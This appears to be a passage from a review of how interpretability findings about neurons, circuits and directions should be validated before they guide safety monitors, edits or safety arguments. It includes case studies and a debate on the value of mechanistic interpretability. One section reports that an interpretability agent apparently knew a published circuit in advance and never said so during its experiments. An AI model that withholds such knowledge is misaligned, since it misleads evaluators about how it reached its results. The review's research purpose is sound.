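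Steering also had a fairly small effect on other abilities. At a strong setting, accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by about three percentage points in both Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy on mathematics problems fell by about two. Such measurements matter if the claim is about the intervention rather than the behaviour's location.

### Fear neurons and a fear direction

Neurons that pass a good test on one task can also have no effect on the decision that matters. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) studied a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that judges whether buildings are unsafe from photographs taken after earthquakes. The model called too few buildings unsafe. In a test set of 65 buildings, it flagged only 10 of the 37 unsafe ones, with no false alarms. Because fear makes people more cautious, Zhou asked whether the model's internal representation of fear could make it more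 cautious too.

Zhou first located fear in two ways, using emotional photographs that showed no damaged buildings. One search found 256 MLP neurons that distinguish frightening scenes from neutral ones. The other produced a direction in the residual stream, which is the difference between the average states on frightening and neutral scenes.

On new photographs, switching off the neurons lowered the share of frightening scenes that the model recognized by 13 percentage points and hardly affected the other emotions. Zhou compared this with four kinds of control, each drawn at random 20 times. Three kinds matched the original neurons in number, layer or activation size, and the fourth repeated the whole search with shuffled labels. None came close to the original effect, though 13 points is only nine of the 70 frightening scenes.

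Changing the neurons' activations barely affected how the model judged the buildings. It called one more building unsafe when Zhou doubled the activations, and also one more when Zhou switched the neurons off. Adding the fear direction raised the number of buildings it called unsafe from 10 to 28, while a random direction of the same length added two and a happiness direction added one. When Zhou subtracted the fear direction, the model called no buildings unsafe.

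A statistical analysis showed that the direction mainly lowered the amount of evidence the model required before reporting damage, and did not make it better at recognizing damage. It also caused 10 false alarms among the 28 other buildings. That may be a good trade when missing an unsafe building is much worse than closing a safe one.

The neurons and the direction were both linked to fear in this model, but only the direction affected the safety decision. Zhou also searched for neurons involved in judging buildings unsafe, and one of these was also in the fear set, about the overlap expected by chance. The study covers one model and a small set of buildings, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a developer who validated the fear neurons on emotional photographs and then used them to try to make the inspections more cautious would have had almost no effect on the decisions.

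## What evidence should a claim meet before it guides a safety intervention?

Evidence that supports one use of a located set of neurons may not support another, as with the fear neurons. Since 2020, researchers have proposed several standards for claims about neurons and circuits. These standards test different things, and none covers every use a developer might make of such a set.

### Claims that could turn out to be false

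In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that interpretability researchers relied too much on intuition and should state hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Their example is a claim about feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one thing, such as curves. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function" can't be refuted because "foundation" is undefined. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" is testable but weak, since some would probably turn up by chance. A better version is that ablating these neurons lowers accuracy.

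The strongest version of a localization claim predicts where ablation will cause damage and how much. For example, ablating a curve neuron should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. This version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on directions across many neurons. If the rival is correct, removing such a direction should do more damage than removing single neurons. A similar claim about 20 refusal neurons might predict that ablating them raises compliance with new harmful requests by at least 20 percentage points, and that ablating matched random neurons raises it by no more than two points.

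Past results support Leavitt and Morcos's case for such predictions. In 2017, researchers found a neuron in a text-prediction network that tracked sentiment, but a later study ablated it and found that the network could detect sentiment almost as well without it. Leavitt and Morcos also trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, the tendency of a neuron to respond to some categories more than others. These networks performed about as well as networks trained without the penalty, and sometimes better. Ablation alone could not have shown this, because it removes a neuron from a network that was trained with it.

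Leavitt and Morcos write that their strongest hypothesis separates necessity from sufficiency, but both of its experiments remove something, so neither tests sufficiency. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies their standard to current causal methods and rates most hypotheses as weakly to moderately falsifiable. It argues that a claim useful for debugging needs a stable causal unit, predictable intervention effects and clear criteria for success. A neuron set that changes with the prompts has trouble meeting the first requirement.

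### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests based on the idea of a perfect circuit. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts, within ten percentage points. In the independence test, the scores of the model without the circuit should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores. In the minimality test, every connection in the circuit should matter more than a connection from a random path that the researchers add to it.

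The tests covered four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers and two that were known in advance because their transformers were compiled from short programs.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (repeating an earlier sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
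| Indirect object identification (IOI) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

None of the four discovered circuits passed all three tests. There were three passes out of twelve, all from the induction and documentation circuits, which come from very small transformers.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that scored very slightly below the model on every prompt would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. Small samples also make the equivalence and independence tests easier to pass, because a circuit passes when researchers find no significant difference or dependence. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these two tests miss a real problem.

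The IOI and later-year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But the researchers could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the later-year circuit's, without making either circuit less faithful.

Ablating either of these circuits also did more damage than ablating the whole model, which makes no sense if the damage measures how necessary the circuit is. This happened when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, but not when they replaced them with zeros. A large effect from ablating a circuit is therefore not enough to validate it.

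### A benchmark for search methods

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a benchmark that compares search methods on the same tasks, models and prompt pairs. It has a private test set, which for IOI uses names and objects that are absent from the public data. To avoid favouring methods that happen to suit one circuit size, the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit with a share $k$ of the connections, the main score is

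$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(k)\rvert\,dk .$$

On this benchmark, where lower scores are better, random circuits scored 0.75 for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small, and the best methods scored 0.02 to 0.03. Circuits with less than 1% of the model's connections make up only a hundredth of the range of sizes the score covers. A method could fail completely on circuits with less than 2% of the connections and still score about 0.02, so the benchmark is a weak test of claims that name a very small set of components.

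Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit and measured how well each method's scores picked out its connections. The best method had an AUROC of 0.81. Patching each connection individually had scored best on GPT-2 Small, but here its AUROC was 0.28, lower than the 0.44 for random scores. The researchers suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time misses their joint effects. A method that produces faithful circuits in one model may therefore not find the true circuit in another.

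The benchmark's other half tests whether a model represents a particular variable. For example, a model might add 17 and 25 by carrying a one. If researchers replace the internal state that supposedly represents the carry with the state from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. With directions trained to fit this hypothesis, Gemma-2-2B gave the predicted answer in only 35% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 65%, even in the best layer. The same method did better at locating the position of the right answer in multiple-choice science questions, where the figures were 88% and 84%. The benchmark can therefore expose a weak hypothesis. But this half uses only prompts that the model answers correctly, while safety researchers often need to explain a model's failures.

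A method's high rank on a benchmark doesn't validate each claim made with that method, but the benchmark can show which practices help. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions worked particularly well in a competition based on MIB.

### Matching the claim to the method

Joshi and colleagues require the evidence for a claim to be at least as high on the causal ladder as the claim. In their checklist, they ask researchers to state what they measured, which alternative explanations remain, what they varied and where the claim stops applying. In one example, they limit a claim to English subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small.

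A researcher can meet this standard by weakening the wording instead of improving the experiment. That helps readers, but a developer still has to find out whether the weaker claim is enough for the intended use. The rungs are also hard to apply consistently. When seven language models labelled the same 186 claims, the share marked as overstated ranged from 34% to 66%, depending on the model. The framework's own materials classify the word "encodes" inconsistently. The checklist lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, but the codebook for labelling papers lists it as a counterfactual claim.

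### A guarantee against small changes in the data

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses circuits that change when the dataset does. The method deletes each example with probability $p$, runs the circuit search on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a part if the search selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and excludes it if the search rejects it in more than that share. It marks all other parts as undecided and also leaves them out of the final circuit.

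The guarantee follows from a simple argument. Suppose someone replaces $r$ examples. With probability $p^r$, a run deletes all of them, so the search receives the same data as before and gives the same result. The share of runs that select a part can therefore fall by at most $1-p^r$. If the share was above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as

$$\tau-(1-p^r)\geq \tfrac12, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r \leq \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}.$$

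With the default values for image models, $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, the limit is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one changed image. Larger datasets allow more deletion, and the paper reports limits of up to 59 changes. But a share above one half can still be below $\tau$, so a part that every run selects could fall to 60% after one change and become undecided. The argument only rules out a switch from included to excluded, which is weaker than the paper's claim that the circuit stays unchanged.

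In GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits had 58% fewer connections than the standard ones for IOI and 75% fewer for the later-year task, a useful improvement with accuracy still at 100%. The image results are harder to interpret. On one set of unusually difficult photographs, the full network was 7% accurate and the certified circuits were 94% accurate. But the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit for crocodiles that answered "crocodile" every time would have scored 100%. Accuracy so far above the full network's also means the circuits aren't reproducing its behaviour.

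Stability doesn't show that a circuit is correct. A search that returned the same ten attention heads for every dataset would pass the stability test however many changes were made to the data. The guarantee doesn't cover a new template, which changes every prompt at once. Anani and colleagues warn against treating a certified circuit as a complete account of a model's behaviour.

### Several explanations can pass the same tests

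Even when a claim passes a perfect test, competing claims may pass it too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers ran every possible circuit in isolation, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

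They then looked for ways to describe each circuit as a sequence of logic gates. Suppose a neuron in the first layer has these activations:

| Inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts any activation above 0.2 as "on", copies the first input if the cutoff is 0.5, and computes AND if it is 0.8. Each choice can lead to a different account of the later neurons. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

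Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit didn't solve the problem. The researchers tried two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons whose states matched each algorithm's steps under every intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether. The researchers also trained many networks of different sizes, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

The practical problem is probably smaller than these counts suggest. Two circuits count as separate even if they differ by only one superfluous connection, and logic gates with adjustable cutoffs are a very permissive form of explanation. The number of explanations also fell when a network had to learn up to four tasks at once, and language models learn far more. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits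 in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. In GPT-2 Small, different defensible choices of method also led to contradictory descriptions of the same behaviour, although some circuits that look different share a mechanism.

If two explanations predict the same result for every intervention a developer plans to make, choosing the wrong one does no harm. The choice matters when their predictions differ for an untested input or intervention.

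### Agreement with an earlier paper is weak evidence

A replicator might instead check whether a new analysis reaches the same conclusion as the published one. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, examined this approach with an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave the agent the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. It could patch activations, inspect attention and write new prompts to test its hypotheses. It then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 judged whether the agent's descriptions matched those in the original papers.

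The agent matched many of the published descriptions, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments. A score based on the final answer therefore did not reflect the agent's additional tests.

Some disagreements pointed to problems in the original papers. One paper had labelled an attention head in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may still fit the prompts in the original task, but an agent that correctly rejected it as a general description would have lost points.

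The agent may also have known the answers in advance. When the researchers asked Claude about the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit without giving it any data, it listed the roles and exact positions of the attention heads. It never mentioned during the experiments that it recognized the task. For other circuits, it could guess plausible roles from the task alone.

To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed scrambled values into its experimental results. Its accuracy on IOI hardly changed until more than 70% of the values were scrambled, then fell sharply. So memory can't fully explain its accuracy, but the test can't show whether the agent tolerated moderate noise because it remembered the answer or because it could still see the pattern.

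Haklay and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. Scores range from −1 to 1, and higher scores mean that the heads within a group are more interchangeable. The experts' groups scored 0.02 to 0.21, while random groups scored −0.28 to −0.18. The experts had therefore found some real structure, though sometimes only a little. The check tests only the grouping, so a coherent group could still have the wrong label.

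Human replicators face a similar problem because they usually know the original result. Predicting the outcome of a new intervention is a better test than reproducing a known label.

### Matching the evidence to the use

Joshi and colleagues suggest that different tasks need different guarantees. A classifier needs only a representation in which the categories remain separable, while editing a single fact requires isolating that fact. The table extends this idea to three safety uses, but it is an analysis rather than a settled standard.

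| Use | What the developer relies on | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The neurons' activity tracks the behaviour | Accurate detection on new prompts, topics and formats; comparison with a simpler detector |
| Edit | Changing the neurons changes the behaviour and little else | Necessity; a larger effect than in a matched control set; preserved capabilities |
| Argument that the model is safe | The behaviour can't occur while the neurons are under control | Everything an edit needs, plus evidence that no other route produces the behaviour |

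A monitor doesn't need a unique set of neurons, or even neurons that cause the behaviour. The necessity requirement applies to edits that remove or weaken something. An edit that adds a signal, such as holding neurons at the level that triggers refusal, can work even if the model normally refuses through another mechanism. Such an edit still needs the control set and the tests of other abilities.

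Shi and colleagues' independence test is the closest existing test for a safety argument. It checks whether the rest of the model still carries information about the task, and only one of the four discovered circuits passed. A developer should also repeat the search with the located components excluded, ablate those components together with any suspected backups, and attack the edited model with prompts designed to restore the behaviour.

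### One set of neurons in three roles

The hallucination neurons in Gemma 3 4B show how the same evidence can be good enough for one use and not for another.

They have some promise as a monitor. Cavus and colleagues trained separate probes for three datasets and reached a balanced accuracy of 92% on biomedical questions, 71% on trivia and 63% on questions typed into a search engine. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rates for wrong and right answers. When wrong answers are rare, a larger share of the monitor's flags are false. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the monitor classifies 71% of each kind correctly, it flags 71 wrong answers and 261 right ones, so about one flag in five is correct. At 92%, more than half of the flags would be correct.

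The study also labelled only questions that the model got right on all ten attempts or wrong on all ten. A deployed monitor would also have to classify questions that the model sometimes gets right, which may be harder. Similar probes did much worse on new kinds of task, so a developer could justify using this monitor only for the kind of question it was tested on. The instability of the neuron set isn't an obstacle here, as long as the chosen set keeps working.

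Suppressing the neurons didn't make the model more accurate, so the evidence doesn't support using that edit to reduce false answers. The evidence is better for an edit that makes the model less willing to accept false information in a prompt, since scaling the neurons had a much larger effect there than scaling random sets. A developer would still need to measure other abilities and use a stricter control. Cavus and colleagues suggest drawing control neurons from those most strongly correlated with the selected ones. If these had the same effect, the edit might still be useful, but the result wouldn't show that the original neurons were special.

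The neurons clearly fail as the basis of a safety argument. Even their effect on compliance with false information was small, so switching them off would leave most of the behaviour in place, which means the model must have other ways to produce it.

Even if a better edit led to no failures on $n$ randomly chosen prompts, the test would only put an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-q)^n$, which drops to 5% when $q$ is about $3/n$. After 3,000 prompts without a failure, the developer could be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1% on prompts of the same kind. This calculation doesn't use the neurons' location, and it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses prompts deliberately. A claim about mechanism would add something only if it justified confidence about prompts that nobody has tried.

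### Should strict tests come first?

Joshi and colleagues think a successful intervention needs a causal explanation before anyone relies on it elsewhere. They point to model edits that stop working when a prompt is paraphrased, and to probes and steering vectors that become unreliable on new data. A developer who knows which assumptions a method depends on can predict these failures. But they concede that counterfactual guarantees are very hard to obtain in practice. Requiring them for every intervention could hold back useful monitors and edits.

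A more pragmatic view accepts interventions that work. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should judge progress by behaviour on well-chosen proxy tasks instead of by internal measures. This avoids rewarding elegant explanations with no practical benefit. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal.

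Both sides need tests on new data, so they are closer than they may appear. The pragmatic standard seems sufficient for a monitor or a limited edit if the held-out prompts differ from the original ones as much as prompts in real use will. It isn't sufficient for a safety argument that covers untested prompts.

Others doubt that locating mechanisms will help with safety at all. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking molecules. They argue that an explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also argue that more than a decade of research has produced almost nothing of practical use. For example, they cite a 2023 study in which researchers spent months finding a circuit for multiple-choice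 questions in a 70-billion-parameter model. The circuit worked less well when the format changed slightly.

AI laboratories also differed on how much to prioritize interpretability. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that Google DeepMind lowered the priority of mechanistic interpretability in March 2025 after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, which did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for more work on interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

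The objection about rare cases applies most to safety arguments, which have to cover them. It applies less to a monitor, which can be useful even if it misses some cases. The effort of analysis may also matter less now that an agent can analyse a component with an average of 14 tool calls, as in Haklay and colleagues' experiments, though faster analysis isn't necessarily more accurate.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. The fear direction changed the building inspections when the fear neurons did not, which supports their preference. But directions must also be tested against control sets, on new prompts and for side effects, and they too can miss rare cases.

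A test could narrow the disagreement. Two teams would predict which new prompts will make an edited model fail, one using only the model's past behaviour and the other also using the proposed mechanism. If the second team did no better, the mechanism would not have strengthened the case for relying on the edit.
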